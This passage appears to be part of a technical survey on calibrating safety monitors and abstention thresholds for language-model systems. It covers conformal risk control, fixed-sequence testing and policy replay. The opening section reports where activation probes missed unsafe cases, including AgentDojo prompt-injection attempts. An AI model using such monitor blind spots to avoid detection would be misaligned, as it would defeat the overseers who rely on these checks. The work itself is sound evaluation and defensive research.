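| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

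On high-stakes conversations, the monitor missed half of the cases at the 5% false-alarm limit despite an AUROC of 0.945. This was partly because the calibration set had only 69 safe examples, so Gao had to set the threshold at the highest safe score, and the monitor raised only a fifth of the false alarms it was allowed. Adding information about the words in the conversation raised detection to 64.2% at the 5% limit and 74.2% at the 10% limit. The words alone gave 37.8% at the 5% limit, so the activations were useful.

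The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration data, but some requests that the model went on to refuse scored no higher than the highest-scoring requests it did not refuse. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. Excluding them lowered detection at the 5% limit only slightly, to 70.7%. Neither this monitor nor the one for high-stakes conversations reached the 80% detection that Gao had required at both limits, with or without the extra text information. The 80% requirement was chosen for this project, and a lower rate might be enough for another application.

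The AgentDojo monitor that averaged over tokens is the probe mentioned earlier, which missed all 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. A monitor can miss every unsafe case at that limit even with this one's AUROC of 0.922. If every unsafe case scored higher than 92% of safe cases but lower than the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold allowing 5% false alarms would catch none of the unsafe cases. Gao also computed this AUROC on single attempts, while the detection figures are for sets of ten attempts at the same case, in which one alarm on a safe attempt counts as a false alarm.

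The last-token monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases at the 10% limit, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts, or 18.7%. Adding text information raised the false-alarm rate to 20.0%. Calibration had put the upper bound on the last-token monitor's false-alarm rate at 8.9%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The test cases therefore probably differed from the calibration cases, a problem that more calibration data from the same source would not have solved. AgentDojo also covered only one type of attack.

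ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 independent safe units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate or the 59 needed for a 5% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as a failure to find a usable threshold, even though the false-alarm rate was zero.

Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. An operator choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse monitor for a 10% limit. However, this test was exploratory, run after Gao had seen the earlier results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, detecting 57.4% of refusals instead of 71.9%.

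## Setting a threshold for releasing or abstaining

If the target looks reachable and the system draws only one draft per prompt, then releases it or abstains, the operator only has to choose the threshold λ. Guaranteeing a limit on the released-and-wrong rate takes one line of arithmetic, but a limit on released risk is harder to guarantee and may need several times as many labelled prompts.

### Limiting wrong answers among all prompts

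The standard method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The operator lists candidate thresholds, runs the generator and monitor on n labelled prompts, and works out a loss for each prompt at each threshold. The loss is one if the system would release a wrong draft, and zero if it would release a correct draft or abstain. With R̂(λ) for the average loss at threshold λ, the operator picks the lowest λ for which

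(n·R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

n·R̂(λ) is the number of wrong drafts released during calibration. Adding one counts the next prompt, whose loss is not yet known, as an error. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system abstains on everything.

In the running example, the system releases 40 wrong drafts on 1,000 calibration prompts. Adding one to each count gives 41/1,001, or 4.1%, which is below a 5% limit. The operator could lower the threshold until the system released 49 wrong drafts, because 50/1,001 is just under 5%.

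The proof compares the operator's threshold with a hypothetical one chosen by someone who also knows the next prompt's label. That threshold, λ′, is the lowest at which the average loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. The operator's threshold keeps this average at or below α even when the next prompt is counted as an error, with a loss of one. The prompt's true loss is at most one, so the operator's threshold also meets the limit with the true loss, and therefore cannot be lower than λ′.

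The proof then uses the monotonicity of the loss. Raising the threshold can turn a release into an abstention but never the reverse, so it can lower the loss on a prompt from one to zero but cannot raise it. Since the operator's threshold is at least λ′, the loss on the next prompt is no larger than it would be at λ′.

The value of λ′ depends on the n + 1 prompts but not on their order. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the group's average loss, which is at most α, and its expected loss at the operator's threshold is no higher.

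The limit holds even with a poor monitor, though the system then abstains more often. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is also close to the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for a 5% limit and 1,000 prompts. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) narrows the remaining gap while still assuming only exchangeability.

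### Why an average guarantee can fail for one operator

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 calibration examples and a 10% limit, 48% of calibration sets lead to a true error rate above 10%. An error in that paper is a prediction set that misses the right answer, but the same calculation applies to the released-and-wrong rate.

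With 500 prompts and a 10% limit, the condition allows 49 errors. At the threshold where the true error rate is exactly 10%, a sample of 500 prompts will show 49 or fewer errors about 48% of the time. When it does, the operator accepts this threshold and usually moves on to a slightly lower one, where the true rate is above 10%.

With more calibration data, the true rate still exceeds the target for about half of calibration sets, but by a smaller amount. With 500 prompts, about 7% of calibration sets lead to a true rate above 12%. With 5,000 prompts, about 1% lead to a rate above 11%.

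To be 90% confident that the limit holds for their own calibration set, the operator has to allow fewer errors. An exact binomial calculation allows about 40 errors in 500 prompts instead of 49. A simpler formula by Duchi allows 32. Hultberg and colleagues quote this formula, and their own method also keeps the guarantee valid as the calibration set grows.

Another way to get a confidence level is to split the data. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of conformal risk control to decide when a language model should abstain. For independent examples, it suggests calibrating separately on several parts of the data and using the strictest threshold. The true rate at any one part's threshold has at most a 37% chance of exceeding 2.72 times the target. With three parts, the rate at the strictest threshold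 exceeds that level only if the rates at all three do, which has a probability of at most 5%. The drawback is that the target must be much stricter than the limit. An operator who wants a 6% limit would have to calibrate each part to about 2.2%.

### Why released risk needs a different method

A stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released, but it can increase their share. In the running example, 40 of 760 released drafts are wrong, or 5.3%. Suppose a stricter threshold rejects another 100 correct drafts and no wrong ones. The released-and-wrong rate stays at 4%, but released risk rises to 40/660, or 6.1%, which exceeds the 6% limit. This can happen when the generator's remaining mistakes are the drafts that the monitor rates most likely to be correct.

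Plain conformal risk control bounds an average over all prompts, so it doesn't cover released risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this average avoids having the random number of releases in the denominator.

One can try to remove the denominator by rewriting the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a loss of one for releasing a wrong draft, zero for releasing a correct draft and α for abstaining. At a given threshold, released risk is at most α exactly when this loss averages at most α. In the example, the average is (40 × 1 + 240 × 0.06)/1,000, or 5.4%, which is below 6%. But this loss isn't monotone, because it rises from 0 to 0.06 whenever a stricter threshold rejects a correct draft.

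The guarantee can fail if the loss is not monotone. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which their method's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

For released risk, this repair makes the system abstain on everything. Every correct draft now has a loss of at least 0.06, because some stricter threshold would reject it. Wrong drafts and abstentions also have a loss of at least 0.06, and the method counts the next prompt as a loss of one. The total loss divided by n + 1 is therefore always above 6%, even with a perfect monitor.

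### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require a monotone loss because it runs a separate statistical test for each candidate threshold. Each test's null hypothesis is that the threshold's true risk is above α. The operator accepts the threshold only if the calibration data would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

For released risk, the test uses only the released drafts. If a threshold releases m calibration drafts and k of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in m drafts when each is wrong with probability α:

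p = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(m, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i drafts out of m. The threshold passes if p ≤ δ. The denominator causes no trouble here because the test takes m as given. If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the released drafts are an independent sample of what the system releases at that threshold. Exchangeability alone would not be enough.

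Testing many thresholds makes a false pass more likely. By the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 20 independent tests of unsafe thresholds at δ = 10% would produce at least one false pass 88% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same drafts, so their tests are far from independent and the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 10%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 10% by testing each of the 20 thresholds at δ/20, or 0.5%, but this makes every test much harder to pass.

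Fixed-sequence testing lets the operator test several thresholds without dividing δ among them. Before looking at the calibration labels, the operator puts the thresholds in order, usually from strict to lenient, then tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The operator can then use any threshold that passed, including the one with the highest release rate on the same calibration data.

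With a 6% limit and δ = 10%, a threshold that releases fewer than 38 calibration drafts can't pass even if all of them are correct, so an operator who starts there stops immediately and certifies no threshold. Learn then Test also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them, which helps when the operator doesn't know where in the list the safe thresholds lie.

### How much data the example needs

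With 1,000 calibration prompts, the example system releases 760 drafts, of which 40 are wrong. If the true released risk were 6%, a sample this size would contain 40 or fewer errors about 22% of the time. This is more than δ = 10%, so the operator can't certify the 6% limit, even though the measured risk is 5.3%. The lowest upper bound the data support is about 6.5%.

With 5,000 prompts in the same proportions, the system releases 3,800 drafts, of which 200 are wrong. The p-value falls to about 2.8% and the threshold passes, with an upper bound of about 5.8%. Real samples will vary around these proportions, so a system with a true released risk of 5.3% would pass a little under three-quarters of the time with 3,800 released drafts.

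The binomial formula works only for losses of zero or one. If an output can be partly wrong, as when a model extracts some of the names in a text, the operator needs a bound for losses anywhere between zero and one. The simplest is Hoeffding's, which with confidence 1 − δ puts the true risk at no more than

R̂ + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ),

where R̂ is now the average loss over the m released drafts. For 3,800 drafts, this adds 1.7 percentage points and gives 7.0%. The example would need about 28,000 prompts before the bound fell to 6%. Hoeffding's formula is so cautious because it allows for losses that vary as much as the toss of a fair coin, with a variance of 0.25. When 5.3% of drafts are wrong, the variance is only 0.05.

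The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance σ̂². In the version that Kotte uses, the upper bound is

R̂ + √( 2σ̂² · log(2/δ) / m ) + 7 · log(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

A betting bound adapts to the data in another way. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the released risk is below α. Each draft with loss r multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ sets the size of the bet. With α = 6% and κ = 0.13, each correct draft increases the wealth by 0.8% and each wrong one reduces it by 12%. If the true risk is 6% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 10%, the operator can therefore certify the threshold if the wealth reaches 10 units.

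After 5,000 prompts in the example's proportions, the gambler would have about 6.7 units. No other fixed bet would have done better on these data. The operator can stop a betting test at any time, but this flexibility makes it less sensitive than the binomial test at a sample size chosen in advance.

Learn then Test has its own bound for graded losses, which combines results by Hoeffding and Bentkus. In the example, this bound gives a p-value of about 7.7% at 5,000 prompts, so it passes. The table below shows roughly how many prompts each method needs to certify the 6% limit with δ = 10% if the example's proportions stay the same.

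| Bound | Calibration prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 2,400 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 4,500 |
| Betting, with the best fixed bet | 6,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 9,600 |
| Hoeffding | 28,000 |

Kotte compared three of these bounds (Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting) across 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, with δ = 10% and fixed-sequence testing throughout. The betting test adjusted its bets as it went, so its result depended on the order of the drafts. Kotte therefore ran it in 22 orders and kept the lowest final wealth.

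At error targets up to 20%, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80. Each bound certified every combination that the weaker ones did. The betting bound still failed to certify almost 90% of combinations, largely because the models' base error rates were far above the targets, so any valid system would have had to abstain often.

Hoeffding sometimes did better than Bernstein at more lenient targets. A lenient threshold releases more errors, which raises the variance towards the level that Hoeffding assumes, while Bernstein still adds its extra term. Kotte concludes that an operator needs only Hoeffding and betting, since betting certified everything that Bernstein did. The comparison left out the exact binomial bound, which would probably have certified more for the question-answering and classification tasks, where each output is either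 right or wrong.

### Average guarantees for released risk

An operator who accepts a guarantee that holds on average needs less data. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, limit the expected share of wrong drafts among those released for a batch of new prompts. If the system releases nothing, the share counts as zero.

The method gives each new draft a nonnegative number E such that the expected value of E times the draft's loss is at most one. A high E is therefore evidence that the loss is small. A simple version fixes the threshold in advance. It sets E to 0 if the monitor rejects the draft, and otherwise to n + 1 divided by one more than the number of wrong drafts released in calibration. In the running example, an accepted draft gets 1,001/41, or 24.4. The condition on E follows from exchangeability, since the new draft is equally likely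 to be any of the n + 1 drafts.

To keep the released-and-wrong rate at or below α, the system releases a draft if E ≥ 1/α. Whenever it releases a draft, αE is at least one, so the loss is at most αE times the loss, and the expected value of that product is at most α. For a 5% limit, E has to be at least 20, so 24.4 is enough. Bai and Jin show that their full version of this rule, which also chooses the threshold from the data, makes the same decisions as conformal risk control.

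To control released risk, each of the τ drafts released from a batch of m must have E ≥ m/(ατ). With 100 prompts and a 6% limit, releasing 76 drafts requires an E of at least 21.9, which the example meets. The 1,000 calibration prompts that were too few for 90% confidence are therefore enough for this average guarantee. However, if the monitor accepts fewer than 69 of the 100 drafts, the required E rises above 24.4 and the system must withhold the whole batch.

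This approach suits a company that processes documents overnight better than a chat service that has to answer each user immediately. With a batch of one, the expected share of wrong drafts equals the released-and-wrong rate, because an abstention counts as zero, so the guarantee no longer limits released risk.

Angelopoulos's method doesn't need batches. It uses the loss that assigns α to an abstention, and corrects for this loss not being monotone. The correction, β, measures how much worse the chosen threshold does on an example, on average, when calibration leaves that example out. The next prompt is always left out of calibration, so aiming for α − β instead of α keeps the expected loss within α. For monotone losses, β is zero and the guarantee is the ordinary one.

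For released risk, β depends on how far the threshold can move when one calibration draft is removed. K is the largest such move, counted in places when the drafts are ranked by score. For targets α below 50%, Angelopoulos proves that β is at most 2(1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where E[K] is the expected value of K. With n = 1,000 drafts, α = 6% and E[K] = 5, this bound is about 0.9 percentage points.

Angelopoulos tested the method on an image classifier, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the images the classifier answered. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test with δ = 10% was much more conservative, as expected of a guarantee with a confidence level. However, Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and leaves open when such estimates are reliable.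 *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proposes a correction that covers all candidate thresholds at once and needs no estimate of stability, but this correction is typically larger.

### Experiments with language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal abstention on question answering with Google's Gemini Pro. They scored each question by how much several answers to it agreed, using the model itself to judge which answers matched. The rate of wrong answers stayed within the limit on several datasets. On a dataset with long answers, this score led to fewer abstentions than scores based on token probabilities. On short trivia answers, the two methods did about equally well.

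Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, score a single attempt instead of generating extra answers. They trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens, then froze the models and calibrated the threshold. Their score is the average improbability of the least probable 10% of tokens in the written answer. Adding up the improbability of all the tokens would penalise long correct answers, and using only the least probable token would make the outcome depend on one unusual word.

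On Omni-MATH, a set of difficult problems, the 8-billion-parameter model with a budget of about 4,000 tokens answered 30.3% of problems wrongly before calibration. Calibrating to a 6.5% limit reduced this to 5.8%. With twice the budget, calibration reduced the rate from 41.8% to 6.5%. On DAPO, another mathematics set, the calibrated rate at the smaller budget was 7.1%, slightly above the limit. Chance could easily explain an excess of this size on 500 test problems, and a guarantee that holds on average also allows it.

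These figures are released-and-wrong rates, which count wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system didn't answer. At the smaller budget on Omni-MATH, the calibrated system answered only about 22.4% of problems, and roughly 26% of those answers were wrong. On a set of programming problems with the larger budget, the released-and-wrong rate was similar, at 4.8%, but only 8.1% of the system's answers were wrong because it answered far more of the problems.

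Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, use Learn then Test to decide which programming tasks a model should refuse. They describe the result as a limit on the risk of failure for accepted tasks. But they average the loss over all tasks, including refused ones, as *CORA* does with proposed actions, so the failure rate among accepted tasks can exceed the limit.

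*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses a model's internal signals to filter descriptions of images, removing individual claims that are likely to be false. One signal is the difference between the model's activations in its middle and final layers while it processes a claim, on the theory that they diverge more when the claim is false. The other is the probability the same model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The second signal separated true from false claims better than the first or an external verifier, and led to fewer abstentions.

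Their loss is the share of false claims among those that remain in a description. Because this share can rise when the filter removes a true claim, they use Hoeffding's bound with a Bonferroni correction. With 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, the correction raises the guaranteed limit on the loss to 17% for a threshold that passes its own test at 10%. Choosing 20 candidates in advance would have lowered the limit to 12.8%, and fixed-sequence testing would have kept it at 10%. Descriptions that lose all their claims count as having no errors, so the 17% limit is for all descriptions, not just those that users receive.

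## Calibrating a system that draws again

With one draw per prompt, the system in the running example leaves 240 of every 1,000 users without an answer. Many of them would get an answer if the system drew again after a rejection. But a threshold that keeps errors within the limit when the system draws once may allow too many errors when it can redraw.

### The retry formula

Suppose the system draws until the monitor accepts a draft, at most N times, and abstains if the monitor rejects all N. With p = 1 − μ for the share of drafts that are correct, two probabilities describe each draw:

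a = hp, the chance that the draft is correct and the monitor accepts it;

s = hp + f(1 − p), the chance that the monitor accepts the draft, right or wrong.

In the example, a is 0.72 and s is 0.76. For the user to receive a correct answer on draw k, the monitor must reject the first k − 1 drafts and then accept a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ · a. Adding up these probabilities for every draw from 1 to N gives the chance that the user receives a correct answer:

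S(N) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and extends it to systems that mix several generators. The formula assumes that drafts for the same prompt are independent. Its first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. Iyengar calls this the precision ceiling because S(N) approaches it but never exceeds it. The second factor is the release rate.

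The ceiling in the example is 94.7%. A limit of one draw gives 72% of users a correct answer, a limit of two gives 89.3% and a limit of four gives 94.4%. Raising the limit from one to four also raises the release rate from 76% to 99.7%. The system still produces only 1.3 drafts per prompt on average because it usually stops at the first.

If all prompts are equally hard, a second draft is as likely to be correct as the first. The same proportion of accepted drafts is therefore wrong on every draw, and released risk stays at 5.3% however many draws the system may make. But the released-and-wrong rate rises from 4% with one draw to 5.2% with four, because more users receive an answer. An operator who had promised a rate of at most 5% would break that promise by allowing four draws.

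### Why hard prompts matter more after each redraw

Now suppose the generator answers 80% of prompts correctly every time and the other 20% wrongly every time. The monitor still accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. With one draw, all the figures are the same as before, but they differ once the system may redraw.

| Maximum draws | Release rate, equally hard prompts | Released risk, equally hard prompts | Release rate, 80/20 mix | Released risk, 80/20 mix |
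|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 5.3% | 76.0% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 5.3% | 86.4% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 5.3% | 91.8% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 5.3% | 96.6% | 17.2% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 5.3% | 99.4% | 19.5% |

Out of 1,000 prompts in the mix, the system releases 720 correct answers and 40 wrong ones on the first draw, leaving 80 easy prompts and 160 hard ones. On the second draw it releases 72 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. By the third draw only 8 of the remaining 136 prompts are easy, so it releases about 7 correct answers and 26 wrong ones.

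Easy prompts gain little from retries because they already have a 90% chance of an answer on the first draw. For a hard prompt, the chance that a wrong answer gets past the monitor rises from 20% with one draw to 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. Retries therefore increase the share of released outputs that come from hard prompts. With unlimited draws, every prompt gets an answer, and released risk returns to 20%, the same as without a monitor.

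Real generators usually fall between these two extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark succeed 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found the same effect in programming. Their monitor was the unit tests that come with the HumanEval benchmark, and they counted an accepted program as wrong if it failed a much larger set of tests. The more attempts a model needed before a program passed, the more likely that program was to be wrong. They attribute this to the mix of tasks, since models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, leaving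 mostly hard ones.

They also built a simple model of the process. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Applying the retry formula to each group gives a released risk of 16.5% with one draw and 28.4% with unlimited draws.

How many draws are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and no program as 0, and subtracted up to 8 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though they subtracted nothing for computation. In the 80/20 mix, a second draw is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2.25 times the reward for a correct one (72/32), and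 a third only if it is less than about 0.3 times the reward. An operator who looked only at S(N), the share of users with a correct answer, would miss this because S(N) never falls as N grows.

### Stronger and weaker generators

Stroebl and colleagues show that redrawing often can't make a cheaper, weaker model as accurate as a strong one. If the strong model is right on 90% of single drafts, and only 85% of the weak model's accepted drafts are correct, no number of redraws will close the gap. On both programming benchmarks they studied, a larger share of accepted programs was wrong when the model was weaker.

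Iyengar describes a later result as a replication of this finding, but it measures a different rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Across 17 models on HumanEval, that share was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which is lower for stronger models.

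Both results can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A strong model that is right 90% of the time, with tests that accept 31% of its wrong programs, has a released risk of 3.3%. A weak model that is right 10% of the time, with tests that accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, has a released risk of 11.9%. The strong model's released risk is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

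An operator who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure f again. Moving the threshold may be enough for monitors that give scores, but unit tests that either pass or fail have no threshold to move. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score the quality of answers, to compare wrong answers from two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that each reward model accepted 90% of each generator's correct answers, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as chance would produce.

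### Replaying the whole policy

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, prove that a threshold valid for single drafts need not be valid for the outputs a system releases. For a given prompt, let q be the chance that the monitor accepts one draft and r the error rate among accepted drafts. Let A be the chance that the whole policy releases something, and r′ the error rate of what it releases. Averaging over prompts gives

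risk of an accepted draft = average of q·r / average of q,

released risk = average of A·r′ / average of A.

In the 80/20 mix with four draws, the easy prompts' weight rises from 0.9 to almost 1 and the hard prompts' weight from 0.2 to 0.59. Released risk more than doubles, even though the error rate within each group does not change. Yin and colleagues show that the gap can be almost as large as possible. If the model can answer almost none of the prompts correctly, a strict monitor can keep the risk of an accepted draft at α, but with enough draws a wrong draft will pass on nearly every prompt.

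Their remedy, SHIP, calibrates the complete policy. For each held-out prompt, the operator draws N drafts once and stores them with their scores. For any candidate threshold, the operator can then work out which draft, if any, the system would have released and check whether it is correct. Each prompt counts once, as a released output or an abstention, however many drafts it took. The operator can use Learn then Test to choose a threshold from these results, as for a single draw.

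To replay every threshold, the operator needs to label only the stored drafts that score higher than all the drafts before them, because no other draft can be the first one accepted at any threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the expected number of such drafts among 16 is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4.

In the 80/20 mix, a replay of 1,000 prompts with four draws would produce about 118 wrong answers among 918, or 13%, far above the 6% limit. To meet the limit while the monitor still accepted 90% of correct drafts, the operator would have to cut its false-accept rate from 20% to about 7%. The error rate among accepted first drafts would then be 1.9%, which leaves room for the errors added by three redraws.

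Yin and colleagues tested SHIP on image generation. FLUX.1-dev generated up to 16 images for each prompt, and the system released the first one the monitor accepted. The monitor was a vision-language model that checked each requirement in the prompt, such as the number of objects or their positions. A second vision-language model labelled images with a loss between 0 and 1, based on its confidence that the image met the requirements, so the risks below are average losses rather than shares of wrong images. They set the limit at 0.30 and used 400 prompts for calibration and another 400 for testing.

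| What the calibration used | Release rate | Released risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 images per prompt, as if independent | 57.3% | 0.310 (0.267–0.355) |
| One image per prompt | 47.3% | 0.196 (0.156–0.239) |
| The whole policy (SHIP) | 43.8% | 0.162 (0.125–0.203) |

Most of the drop from 0.310 to 0.162 that Yin and colleagues emphasise has little to do with redrawing. The first method treats 6,400 images of 400 prompts as 6,400 independent examples. This makes the allowance for chance about a quarter of what it would be with one image per prompt, which permits a looser threshold. Avoiding that mistake lowers the risk to 0.196, as they point out. Both methods that use prompts as the unit stayed well within the limit of 0.30, and their intervals overlap. The first method's 0.310 is too close to 0.30 to show that it broke the limit.

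A comparison at one fixed threshold is better evidence that redrawing raises risk. At the loose threshold from the table's first row, accepted images had an average loss of 0.211, while images released after up to 16 draws had an average loss of 0.310. Redrawing changed how much each prompt counted toward the average, which added 0.108. The choice of image within each prompt made no clear difference, as expected if the draws are independent and the system releases the first image that passes.

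People also checked the released images and found at least one unmet or uncertain requirement in 38% of those from the first method and 28% of those from SHIP. This supports the direction of the result, but the guarantee covers only the loss that the labelling model assigns.

The figures in the table are also not certified, because Yin and colleagues searched many thresholds without correcting for the search. Their certified version fixes 201 thresholds in advance and divides δ = 10% among them. With 175 released images, this increases Hoeffding's margin from 8 to 15 percentage points. Across 200 random splits of the stored images, the certified version never exceeded the limit in testing and released an image for 39.1% of prompts on average. The uncorrected version exceeded the limit in two splits and released an image for 47.4% of prompts on average.

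Stored drafts are no longer enough if a rejection changes what the generator does next, as when the system tells it what was wrong with the last draft. A stricter threshold then leads to different later drafts, so the operator may have to run the system again for each threshold. With 400 prompts and 201 thresholds, that is 80,400 runs. Yin and colleagues leave open how to reduce this number, and report only uncertified results for such systems. When the system rewrote the prompt after each failure, calibrating the whole policy lowered released risk to 0.176, from 0.328 with the method that pools all images. Other systems redraw one piece of an answer at a time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in the monitor can then build up over a long answer.

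Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, offer an alternative to replay for systems with no fixed maximum number of draws. In effect, the system has a 10% chance of abstaining before each draw. Otherwise, it draws a draft and releases it if it passes the monitor. If the monitor accepts a share q of drafts for a prompt, the system abstains on that prompt with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q), which is 11% for the easy prompts in the 80/20 mix and 36% for the hard ones. Emmenegger and colleagues estimate q and the error rate among accepted drafts from 20 ordinary drafts per calibration prompt, so they can calculate the effect of redrawing at every threshold.

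Their guarantee holds on average, and abstentions do not count as errors. It is exact for a system that chooses among 20 stored drafts and approximate for one that keeps drawing new drafts, though the approximation improves with more calibration drafts. In tests on biographies written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the error rate stayed within the limit. But the biographies that users would have received contained at least one false claim slightly more often than those from an older method, which deletes doubtful claims.

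### The first accepted draft or the best one

The system can also draw all N drafts and release the highest-scoring one if it passes the threshold. At the same threshold, this policy answers the same prompts as stopping at the first accepted draft, since both release a draft whenever at least one of the N passes. Hard prompts therefore gain just as much weight. Picking the highest-scoring draft helps only if higher-scoring drafts for the same prompt tend to be better. It makes no difference in the 80/20 mix, where the drafts for each prompt are either all right or all wrong.

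For the image generator, picking the best image helped a lot. At the loose threshold, the best of 16 images had an average loss of 0.225, compared with 0.310 for the first accepted one. When Yin and colleagues set the thresholds so that both policies had a risk of 0.166, the policy of picking the best image answered 49.5% of prompts, and the policy of stopping at the first accepted one answered 44.8%. Picking the best image took more computation because it required 16 images per prompt instead of 10.6.

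The choice also affects how the operator can calibrate. Suppose the first draft is correct and scores 0.7, and the second is wrong and scores 0.8. A system that stops at the first accepted draft releases the correct one at a threshold of 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.75. Raising the threshold can therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the loss isn't monotone and plain conformal risk control no longer works, even for the released-and-wrong rate. If the system always picks the highest-scoring draft, the threshold decides only whether to release it. The loss is then monotone, and the method from the previous section applies unchanged.

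*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that control robots. The model proposes eight versions of a movement, and the system picks the one its verifier ranks highest. The system carries it out only if a separately trained predictor rates it safe enough. In simulation, 8.6% of movements were unsafe without the option to abstain, mostly because the robot used too much force. With a 5% limit, the system carried out 80% of movements, and 3.1% of those were unsafe.

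Singh and colleagues claim that the 5% limit applies to the movements the robot carries out. But their formula averages over all decisions, as *CORA* does, so if the robot carries out 80% of movements, up to 6.25% of those could be unsafe. In repeated splits of 1,250 simulated decisions, at most 5% of the movements carried out were unsafe in 94% of splits. With 250 decisions, this was true in 86% of splits.

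They also tested disagreement among the candidates, a score that takes almost no extra computation once a system draws several. Disagreement was nearly useless for predicting unsafe movements, with a correlation of −0.007. The system had produced the eight candidates by adding random noise to one movement, and disagreement tracked the amount of noise, with a correlation of 0.98. When the model generated the candidates through its own random choices, as language models usually do, disagreement carried some information about safety, but much less than the trained predictor.

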